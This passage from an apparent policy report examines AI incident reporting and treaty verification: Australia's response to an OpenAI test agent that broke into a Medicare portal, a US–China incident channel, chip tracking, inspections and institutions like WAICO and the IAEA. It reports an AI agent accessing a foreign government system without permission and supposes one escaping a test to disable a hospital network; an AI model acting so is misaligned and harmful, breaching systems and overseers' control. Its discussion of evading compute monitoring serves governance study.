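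A 72-hour reporting deadline like New York's would have cut the second delay by 27 days, so Australia would have heard by 14 August. OpenAI said it had spent that delay "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A company needs to check that a breach is real, but it can send a short first notice and correct it later. The deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

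The Australian government caused most of the third delay. OpenAI had written to an address meant for security tips from the public, and Services Australia's staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, the same day, but the prime minister's office did not hear about it for another four days. A duty to report to one office with staff on call day and night would have helped, if that office also had to pass on serious reports.

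A duty to publish incidents could have cut some of the last five days. A short delay is easier to defend at this stage, because announcing a flaw before engineers have fixed it can lead others to exploit it.

The portal's flaw probably stayed open for most of the summer, and anyone else could have found it in that time. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that exploiting a security flaw used to take about two and a half years and now takes about ten hours with AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). If Burke is even roughly right, 72 hours is too long for the victim to wait. The company should warn the victim at once and send the regulator a fuller report later.

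### What Australia plans to require

Albanese ordered a rapid review of the incident and on 10 November accepted all 18 of its recommendations. Marles said the review had found Australia's cyber defences to be strong, Stanciuc reported. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese had also wanted investigators to explain why government systems failed to detect the breach. The government has not published the findings behind the recommendations, so outsiders cannot see what explanation the investigators gave.

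Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the main recommendations. One is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents. Another is that it explore ways to encourage reports of near misses. A third raises the possibility of a new crime, committed when a company's model does harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that none of this yet obliges a company to report anything.

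The government promised to go further in a law it plans to introduce in 2027. Frontier developers that want to operate in Australia would have to keep their models secure throughout development, report incidents quickly and allow independent evaluation. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement gives no start date and no threshold for deciding which companies or models the rules would cover.

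The condition about operating in Australia is important because a developer with no business there could let an agent break into the same portal and have little to fear from the new regulator. The threat of a penalty should influence OpenAI, which has Australian customers to lose.

### Rules attached to the market

The European Union has used the same approach on a much larger scale. Under its AI Act, a developer outside the EU that offers a general-purpose model there must normally appoint a representative in the EU. The representative keeps the technical documents and answers the authorities. The European Commission can therefore ask about a model trained in California without sending an inspector there. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it or order the model off the European market.

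This works only if staying in the market is worth more to the company than avoiding the rules. Suppose meeting a country's requirements costs a company $50 million a year. The company would comply to keep $2 billion in annual profit from a large market, but might leave a small one where it earns $40 million. If the small country copied rules the company already followed in the EU, complying might cost only $5 million more, and the company would stay. Smaller countries can therefore demand more if they use common rules than if each writes its own.

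Incident reports are among the easiest things to demand. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report break-ins by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Access to unreleased models requires far more staff time and security from a company, and would be harder for one small country to obtain.

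An Australian parliamentary committee wants AI companies to accept embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", but would let companies that train their models abroad meet the requirement through the network of AI safety institutes, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). One team in San Francisco could then examine a model for several governments, so the company wouldn't have to answer the same questions for each of them. However, Australia would learn only what the institute doing the work was able to see and allowed to share.

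Market rules are much weaker against models that anyone can download. Users in Sydney or Manchester can run a Chinese model on their own computers even if its developer has no office or paying customers in their country. The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that such models are easy to adopt and hard to control after release. A government could still regulate the hospitals and banks that use them, but it wouldn't learn from this how the developer had trained or tested the models.

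Foreign governments may also object to rules that mostly affect their companies. The US government had already criticised Australia's social media rules before the Medicare breach, Cyprus Mail reported. A government that expects trade retaliation may enforce its AI rules less strictly than the written penalties suggest.

### Access by agreement

Britain relies on voluntary agreements between developers and its AI Security Institute. These gave the institute access to Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026 and later to GPT-6 Astra without its cyber filters.

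The Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. If that is right, the British government lost early access to a leading model less than six months after getting Mythos. Earlier cooperation had created an expectation of access, but the government had no legal power to demand it.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that companies will tell the institute about incidents, or that anyone will act if the institute considers a model more dangerous than its developer does. The committee identifies ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including the lack of powers to obtain models and to halt their deployment.

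A legal power would give Britain a firmer claim to access, but the institute's work would still be difficult. Most of the leading developers are outside British jurisdiction, so Britain would need to tie the power to its own market, as the EU does. Even then, a reluctant company might provide the model and little else. Evaluators get better results when the developer's engineers explain how the model works, and that kind of help is hard to require by law. Britain could keep the voluntary agreements for close technical work and use the law only when a company refused access.

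### When the host government steps in

A developer's home government can overrule arrangements with foreign customers or institutes. The US government did so in June 2026, when it issued a directive restricting foreign users' access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic has its headquarters and most of its staff in the United States, so it could hardly disobey the order to satisfy a foreign government.

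Such an order can weaken both market rules and voluntary agreements. If the host government bars a company from selling a model in Europe, the Commission can no longer threaten to remove that model from the European market. An institute that tests a model through the company's servers could also lose its access unless the order made an exception for safety testing. Countries that rely on an American developer's cooperation therefore also need the US government's consent.

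Restricting foreign users does not protect foreign countries from accidents. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was running in OpenAI's internal tests, and it could reach an Australian server whether or not any Australian had an account. A complete ban on foreign customers could leave a country just as exposed to such agents, with fewer ways to find out about them.

Diplomacy can fill some of the gap. Albanese complained directly to Sam Altman, and OpenAI later apologised. This is a reasonable way for an ally to deal with an American company after the fact, but it only works if the company has already admitted what happened. Governments could instead agree to pass on to each other what their own companies report. The United States and China have started discussing an arrangement like this.

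### The US–China incident channel

On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met a Chinese team led by Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that Washington had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. The official Chinese account, reported in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the exchanges as candid and constructive.

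Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that their summit ended without a formal AI agreement. But the White House announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for serious incidents. It gave no date for the channel to open, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom.

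Suppose that an American company's agent escapes from a test and disables a hospital network in Shanghai. Several things would have to happen before Beijing received a useful warning, and most of them still lack a rule or a responsible office:

| Step | Is there a rule? | Is there an office? |
|---|---|---|
| The company notices | Only a voluntary American promise to monitor models | The company's own security team |
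| Its government is told | No federal duty; some state laws cover some incidents | State offices, but no named federal one |
| The incident meets a threshold | None published | None named |
| The other state is warned | No published deadline or list of contents | None named |
| The two governments respond | None published | None named |

The same reporting chain would be incomplete if the company were Chinese. Several Chinese ministries share the supervision of AI, and neither the Chinese nor the US government has publicly said which ministry would receive the company's report and contact Washington.

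Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that the US and China would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Otherwise, the channel between the two governments could carry only what a company chose to disclose or what a government discovered for itself. Australia's experience suggests this could take months. Triolo also expected each government to need technical staff for the job, perhaps at its existing AI safety body.

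Settling the threshold is harder than settling the staffing. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. Under the American proposal, officials would have to decide whether a break-in at a statistics portal threatened national security.

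A low threshold would produce many warnings about minor events, and officials could soon treat all warnings as routine. California alleges 80 incidents at OpenAI alone. With a high threshold, officials might hear nothing until a hospital had closed. They could instead use two levels, with a weekly list of minor break-ins and an immediate call about anything still spreading or affecting essential services. For the worst cases, such as an incident affecting nuclear command systems, Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that communication should quickly reach both leaders.

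Even a complete chain would often fail if each step were only fairly reliable. If the first four steps each worked in time in 80% of cases, independently of one another, the other country would get a timely warning in only about 41% of cases. Automatic rules help by removing some of the decisions. For example, a company could be required to notify a national office whenever its agent entered a foreign system without permission, before anyone had judged how serious the incident was.

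The dialogue that should settle these details was due to hold its next exchange by November. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Bessent saying the United States had "begun that important work". He expected the two countries to exchange testing practices and set up a direct channel for prompt warnings. But he was describing plans in a speech to an American audience, not the outcome of a meeting with Chinese officials.

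Six days later, the talks had not yet taken place, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither government is known to have announced a meeting or a result since then, so the channel remains a plan.

Military officials from the two countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. This was a separate working group, and the American side gave no details of any agreement. Beijing had suspended a military hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The countries agreed to restore it in November 2023, but used it little. Either government might likewise be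 tempted to close an AI channel in protest during a crisis, when it would be most valuable.

### What a warning gives away

The main objection to sharing incident reports is that they reveal weaknesses. An attacker may learn how to enter a system that is still vulnerable, or a rival may learn how a developer's controls failed and what its newest model can do. Triolo told VOA that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

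A useful first warning can leave most of this out. OpenAI's email to Services Australia explained how the agent had got in, what it had read and what the company had not found. It offered a briefing and further evidence, but didn't need to explain how the model was trained. Staff confirmed the flaw four days after seeing the email. The victim needs those technical details immediately, but other countries could receive a general warning first and the details once the flaw is fixed.

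Companies also fear that regulators will use the companies' own reports to punish them. The Australian committee proposes extending "limited-use" protection, which would stop regulators from basing penalties on information that companies must give to certain authorities. Piper Alderman explains that regulators could still investigate independently and base penalties on other evidence. This protection would matter more if Australia created the new criminal offence, because executives facing prosecution would have more reason to keep quiet. The protection should not cover a company that reports late or leaves out important facts, because that would reward the behaviour that made the Medicare case worse.

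Governments have a conflict of interest too. If an American agent found a way into a Chinese power grid, the US government would learn from the company's report about a flaw that its intelligence agencies might want to keep for their own use. Officials could delay the warning or decide that the incident fell below the threshold. They would be less tempted to if the company had to notify the victim directly, as OpenAI did in Australia, though a government could still forbid the notice on national security grounds.

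The government that receives a warning also has to decide whether to believe it. It can compare the reported times and files with its own computer logs, but it can't tell from them whether the agent acted by accident, as the other side claims, or whether somebody ordered the attack. To check that, its experts would need records from inside the foreign company, which a notice sent through the channel would not give them access to.

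## How compliance with an international agreement could be checked

A government that can't check a foreign company's account of one accident would find it even harder to check a foreign government's promise that no company in its country is training a forbidden model. It would have to rule out secret work anywhere in that country, and the foreign government would not let it search every computer. Most proposals narrow the search by monitoring AI chips.

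### Why most proposals start with chips

Training a model takes data, algorithms and computing hardware. Data and algorithms fit on a few drives, and people can copy them without leaving a trace. Electricity is easier to measure, but factories and homes use it too. AI chips are physical objects with a narrower range of uses, so inspectors can count them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer-reviewed, focuses on chips for these reasons.

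Few companies can make the most advanced chips. TSMC alone makes about 90% of them, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. However, China is building its own supply chain, so monitors would also need access to Chinese factories.

Suppose an agreement banned training runs of more than 10^25 operations, the size that developers must already report to the European Commission. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that a company gets 40% of that speed in practice. A cluster of 16,000 chips would then perform

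16,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^18 operations a second

and would reach the limit in

10^25 ÷ (6.4 × 10^18) ≈ 1.56 million seconds, or about 18 days.

At roughly $30,000 each, the chips would cost nearly $500 million. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need about 290 days for the same run. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has can therefore work out the largest run it could have finished since the last visit. If inspectors came once a month, the larger cluster could finish a forbidden run between visits, but the smaller one couldn't.

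Baker and colleagues divide the checking into four tasks. Verifiers must confirm that companies did the computing they declared, that this computing followed the rules, that known data centres did no other computing, and that the country has no hidden clusters. A government that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check. If verifiers would catch 95% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden clusters, it would build a hidden cluster, and the high detection rate for false declarations would do little to prevent cheating.

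To avoid depending on one check, Baker's team propose six layers of verification: security features inside the chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could eventually cover all four tasks. Most would build on declarations and inspections, and the methods are at very different stages:

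| Method | What it shows | What it exposes | Does it exist now? | Time to develop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring data centres | Where a country says its chips are | Locations and sizes of sites | Not as a system between rivals | Months |
| Tracking chips | Whether chips have gone missing | Customers and supply chains | Partly, for export controls | Quick for new chips, longer for those already sold |
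| On-site inspection | Whether the declared chips are there, and whether they are on | Layout and security of the site | In other industries | Months, if governments agree |
| Features inside chips | Which code and data a chip used | Possibly everything, if the security fails | Early versions | Two to five years, plus time to replace or refit chips |
| External devices | Whether traffic and power use fit the declared work | Some traffic or power data | Mostly as designs | Perhaps months for simple devices, years for a full system |
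| Interviews and whistleblowers | Cheating that staff know about | Trade secrets and private information | In other fields | Little preparation |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret plans | Possibly the spying country's sources | Yes | None to begin |

### Declaring and tracking chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The declaration would give each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Countries would update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

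A list of clusters proves little by itself, but it makes cheating easier to establish, because once a country has declared its list complete, any unlisted cluster is a violation, whatever its chips were used for. Governments may worry that an enemy could use the list to choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, despite the same danger.

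Inspectors would test whether the list is complete by tracking chips from the factory until they are destroyed, checking a random sample along the way. Nvidia was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so 16,000 would have been about 1% of that year's H100 supply. If 1% of chips were missing, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% were missing, the sample would have to be about 3,000 for the same chance. Checking that many chips is manageable, provided that inspectors can ask to see any chip.

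Chips sold before tracking began are harder to account for, because nobody has a complete record of where they went. Scher and colleagues argue that these chips can't be ignored, even though new chips will soon far outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many untracked chips exist, not on their share of the total.

Some of this work has already started because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips and needs to know where they end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspections of data centres and checks on whether a customer's declared use fits its line of business as relatively established. Audits of how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer would be new, though existing technology and legal frameworks could support them. The study suggests that export controls could serve as a trial for later agreements.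 They are useful for testing the technology but tell us little about whether countries would cooperate, because the country under inspection has not agreed to the restrictions.

Tracking would also help a government that didn't want an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that cooperation may be unnecessary if export controls and strong security preserve the American lead.

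### Inspectors in data centres

Governments already put permanent inspectors in private businesses, such as American slaughterhouses, which can't operate without one on site. Inspectors at a computing cluster can compare serial numbers with the declaration, install cameras and confirm that the cluster is switched off. But a rack of chips looks much the same whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model.

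Inspectors also see things that have nothing to do with the agreement, which can put a country's security at risk. In the University of Oxford study *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) regard this conflict between transparency and security as the central political problem for some agreements. It is worst where military or intelligence agencies also use the inspected building. The researchers advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive equipment now, which would make later inspections less threatening and doesn't require anyone else's consent.

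An agreement also needs a way to decide when to inspect a suspicious site that isn't on the list. A proposal published by Uppsala University (2026) begins with remote monitoring of power grids, chip exports and patterns of cloud use. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection. Under past arms control agreements, states didn't formally demand surprise inspections when a great power backed the suspected country, so the proposal doesn't rely on another state to make the accusation. An automatic trigger would produce some false alarms, but an inspection required by a fixed rule is less insulting than one prompted by an accusation.

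### Checking a computation without reading it

Verifiers need information about the code, data and weights to find out what a cluster is computing. A rival would most like to steal these same things, so a company could reasonably refuse to let foreign officials copy them, and a government could refuse on its behalf.

One solution uses security features inside the chips. Secure boot ensures that a chip starts only with approved system software, which could keep a signed record of the chip's work. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. Some AI chips already have it, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology.

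Current chip security features are probably too weak to withstand a determined government. Baker and colleagues cite a report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of these features. Engineers often can't repair a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. The United States and China would also each have to trust chips designed in the other country. Scher and colleagues repeat an earlier estimate that good security features would take two to five years to develop, and they think refitting existing chips might take another one or two.

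Separate devices avoid some of these problems because both countries can examine a simple device more easily than an advanced chip. Network taps record samples of the data that chips exchange, and sensors measure how much power the chips use. If a company declares a small job but its chips draw enough power for a large one, verifiers know something is wrong, but not what.

Harack and colleagues think such devices could be ready after as little as several months of focused work. The RAND paper is more cautious about the strongest version, which would record all traffic between individual chips, because manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware around the chips and verifiers might need millions of devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler recorder on the link between the data centre and the outside world. This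 would need far fewer devices, but verifiers would still have to work out from the recordings whether the computing followed the rules.

Both approaches could feed into a neutral data centre that the two countries build and guard together. In the design Harack and colleagues describe, hardware that both countries have inspected turns the code, data and results into short strings, known as cryptographic commitments, while a company trains a model. A string doesn't reveal the data behind it, but different data would produce a different string. The verifiers keep the strings. Later the company sends the original data to the neutral centre, where a program checks it against the strings. Other programs then test whether the work followed the rules, without either government seeing the data.

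The centre could also repeat randomly chosen parts of the training to see if they give the declared results. Researchers still need better ways to recognise records made up to pass this test. A verifier might also write a test that leaks secrets through its answers. Letting the centre release only a "yes" or "no" would limit such leaks, but inspectors would learn very little from an ambiguous case.

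Harack and colleagues conclude that nobody could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make this possible. Baker and colleagues are also fairly optimistic, though they give no date. The two studies share an author, Miles Brundage, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

Baker's team found that most of the technical problems in checking compliance were receiving little or no work in early 2025. One funding programme had awarded $4.1 million in 2024, and another expected to spend $2–10 million. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposed a system that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres. It also asked other researchers whether they agreed on the aims and on which threats to guard against, so the field was still settling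 basic design questions in June 2026.

### Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence

Verifiers can check compliance partly by talking to employees, which requires no new technology. Large training projects involve many employees, and a secret is harder to keep when more people know it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini.

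If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 94%. With 30 people, it would be 26%. The real chance could be much lower in a country that punishes informants severely, because fear would affect everyone at once. It could also fall as AI systems take over more of the work, since fewer people would need to know, though some would still have to build the data centres and supervise the project.

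Interviews can reveal a violation that nobody meant to report, for example when two engineers give different accounts of the same month. They can also reveal trade secrets, so Baker and colleagues suggest limiting questions to an agreed list of topics. They say better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but they don't recommend developing the technology, because governments could abuse it. Interviews and whistleblowers are quick to set up but not dependable enough to support an agreement on their own, so Harack and colleagues would use them alongside other methods.

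Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without the host government's cooperation, using satellites, intercepted messages and human sources, and they already do this kind of work. But they can't reliably see every computation in a rival's data centres, and a government that publishes its evidence may lose the source. If it withholds the evidence, other countries have to decide whether to believe an accusation they can't check. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller countries could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, because each has a strong interest in catching the other, though each might also have an interest in exaggerating the other's violations.

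### The most demanding proposal

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would use nearly all these methods. Its purpose is to prevent superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers can show that it is safe. It would ban training above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the limit in the 18-day example. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than that. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

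Training runs using between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need permission. Smaller runs would be exempt. A developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation needed. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after confirming that the code used only techniques from an approved list. They could monitor the training and obtain copies of the model, and the treaty's technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

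The treaty would protect secrets mainly by restricting what inspectors can do. They would read data under supervision, the site would log their access, and they could not take away storage devices. This is simpler than using a neutral data centre, but it would still let a Chinese official read an American company's training code. Such secrets would lose much of their value while the agreement kept anyone from using them to train a larger model, but they would regain it if the agreement collapsed.

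All clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in declared facilities. Inspectors should be able to reach any of these facilities within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. If they couldn't verify what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off. The treaty could therefore start before the monitoring technology was ready, though this rule could leave very expensive data centres idle.

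The treaty is less strict with some military and intelligence sites, where automated monitoring could replace much of the physical access. Governments would probably insist on this exception, but they could also hide a project most easily at these sites. The United States and China would form the executive council, which approves surprise inspections and acts only by consensus. Each could apparently veto inspections on its own territory, a weakness that the Uppsala proposal tries to avoid with automatic triggers.

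### When training needs less computing

Counting chips works less well as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. They also calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster the treaty leaves unmonitored, would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. This assumes that each chip works about two and a half times as fast as in the 18-day example, because it uses less precise arithmetic and wastes less time. If the trend continued, the unmonitored cluster would soon be enough:

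| Years after the treaty starts | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |

Scher and colleagues gave the treaty some margin by setting a limit below the level at which they expected models to be dangerous in 2025. The treaty's technical body could also lower the limits, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumers' computers, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

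Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Such a ban is much harder to verify than a limit on chips, since a researcher can develop an idea with a notebook and a small computer. They think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for officials to interview them and keep track of where they work. They admit that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more.

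Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could permanently stop a particular ability from spreading. Their more modest goal is to use verification to understand the newest models and prepare defences before others catch up. An agreement could achieve that even if it lasted only a few years.

### Progress after training

A limit on initial training does not cover the progress that comes later. The treaty also limits further training, which addresses part of this, but it does little about the computing that models use in operation because its main aim is to prevent new models. Scher and colleagues explain that checking whether someone is creating a new model is much easier than checking whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. With the algorithms of 2025, for instance, chips had to exchange far more data during training than when answering users, so slow connections between chips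 could prevent training while still letting them answer users.

They judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable of contributing much to the creation of superintelligence. That judgement now looks outdated, given how much of its research Anthropic credits to Claude. An agreement made now would probably have to distinguish an AI agent improving a hospital's software from one designing a better AI model, although both are writing code. To do that, verifiers would need to know what users ask for and what the agents answer, which is even more private than training data.

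### Small and hidden sites

The size of a cluster affects both how quickly it can break a limit and how easily others can find it. The next table combines the speeds from the 18-day example with Scher and colleagues' judgements about detection:

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^25 operations | Could others find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | Yes, it is hard to hide |
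| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | Probably |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | Perhaps only with great difficulty |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in a month, so the limit is difficult to enforce against one. Developers may also learn to train one model across many small sites. Harack and colleagues assumed that this would work almost as well as training in one place. They still thought verification was possible, but it would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Satellites would help less, but chip tracking would matter more because most of the chips would still come from the same few factories.

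A higher limit would be much easier to check. California's law sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. To perform that many within a year, a hidden cluster would need about 8,000 H100s, which is close to the size that intelligence agencies can probably find. But every model below that limit would be legal, and if algorithms keep improving at the same rate, in two years developers could build a model within the limit that would take 9 × 10^26 operations today.

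## Which institutions could do the work

If better algorithms can undermine a training limit within two years, somebody has to keep lowering it, inspect data centres and punish violations. No existing body could do all this worldwide, but several could do part of it. Other fields show how governments have given international bodies stronger powers, or failed to.

### Six functions

The work divides into six functions. Somebody has to assess the science, so that governments start from the same facts. Somebody has to fund research that companies won't pay for, and somebody has to set standards, such as which tests a model should pass before release. Countries need to exchange incident reports, or each will learn only from its own accidents. Inspectors have to check what companies and governments claim, and somebody has to enforce the rules by penalizing violations.

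Governments find scientific reviews much easier to accept than data centre inspections, because they give up almost nothing by reading a review but lose some control over their own territory when foreign inspectors enter.

One organisation could do several jobs, which would require fewer staff and let inspectors use what they find to improve the standards. But a country accused of cheating would have a reason to attack the organisation's science, and companies might report fewer accidents to an office that could also fine them. The United States separates these jobs in aviation, where one agency investigates crashes and another regulates airlines.

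### Five candidates

Five bodies already do some of this work or might take it on. The newest is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China leads.

| Body | Power over companies | Staff and money | Members | Access to companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | None | Members lend their own staff | Nine countries and the EU at its founding, without China | Through each member's own agreements or laws |
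| EU AI Office | Strong, for models on the EU market | More than 125 staff in 2025, paid by the EU | The EU's 27 countries | By legal demand, but little for internal models |
| OECD reporting scheme | None | A small part of the OECD's secretariat | Mostly rich democracies, but any company can report | Only what companies choose to write |
| UN system | None directly, though the Security Council can bind states | A 40-member scientific panel with a small support staff | 193 countries | None by right |
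| WAICO | None announced | No published figures | 38 signatories, without any Western country | None announced |

The network has many of the best testers outside the companies, but it has no treaty backing and cannot require developers to take part in its tests. If Britain's institute gets early access to a model, the Kenyan and Japanese institutes do not automatically get it too.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, so it can use the Commission's powers over developers. But many of its staff work on other things, including promoting AI in European industry. It also answers only to the EU. Under the AI Act, the Commission can share confidential information with a foreign regulator only if the two have a confidentiality agreement. If the Office learned something alarming about an OpenAI model, it might be unable to pass the details on to Australia.

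The OECD, an economic organisation based in Paris, runs a reporting scheme for the G7 countries. Since February 2025 companies have been able to complete a common questionnaire that covers how they identify risks, protect their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes their answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Common questions make companies easier to compare, but nobody checks the answers, and a company can describe its procedure for handling incidents without mentioning any incident. The OECD also collects news reports of AI incidents, but this misses incidents that companies keep secret.

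The United Nations has the most members and, in theory, the most legal power. In 2004 the Security Council ordered every country to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. It could issue a similar order about AI, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, could veto it. The General Assembly can only make recommendations. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, publishes voluntary technical standards.

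### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. Others soon joined, and in November China became the first country to ratify the agreement, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that the organisation had 38 founding members and was not yet fully operational.

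A Council will make WAICO's decisions, and a Secretariat in Shanghai will carry them out. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists three priorities. WAICO is to help developing countries build AI skills through training and joint research, match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support the UN's work on AI. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that WAICO itself operates outside the UN system.

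WAICO also promises to reduce risks and promote safe AI, but inspecting developers is not among its priorities. The Council can set up working groups, so it could later create one on incidents or testing. Such a group would be valuable if Chinese developers took part.

WAICO's appeal to poorer countries is easy to understand. AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* cites a June 2026 study that compared WAICO with 15 existing bodies and found that none of the eight Western or like-minded ones put development at the centre of its work. A country with few computers may care more about AI that works in its own languages than about how a Californian company tests its newest model.

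So far, the offer is fairly small. Xi Jinping announced 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play*. If these were split evenly among just the other 37 signatories, each would get about 27 a year.

SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will bring real diversity or spread standards that China has written. Kenya could help keep WAICO in touch with the Western bodies, since it signed WAICO's founding agreement and also helped found the network of AI safety institutes. It could pass published test methods between the two, including what the network learned about testing models in Kiswahili, without waiting for the US and China to agree on anything.

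### Nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the best-known model for an AI inspectorate. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and it began work in July 1957. It offered countries help with civil nuclear technology in exchange for letting inspectors check that they did not use it for weapons.

The inspections are largely accounting. A country declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras. If the records show 100 fuel assemblies at a reactor and the inspectors count 98, the operator has to explain the difference. Counting AI chips against a declaration would work much the same way.

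For decades IAEA inspectors concentrated on material that countries had declared. Iraq took advantage of this to run a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at a site the inspectors regularly visited. The IAEA learned the programme's extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information, access to undeclared places and the right to look for traces of nuclear material in the environment. Each country decides whether to accept it, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

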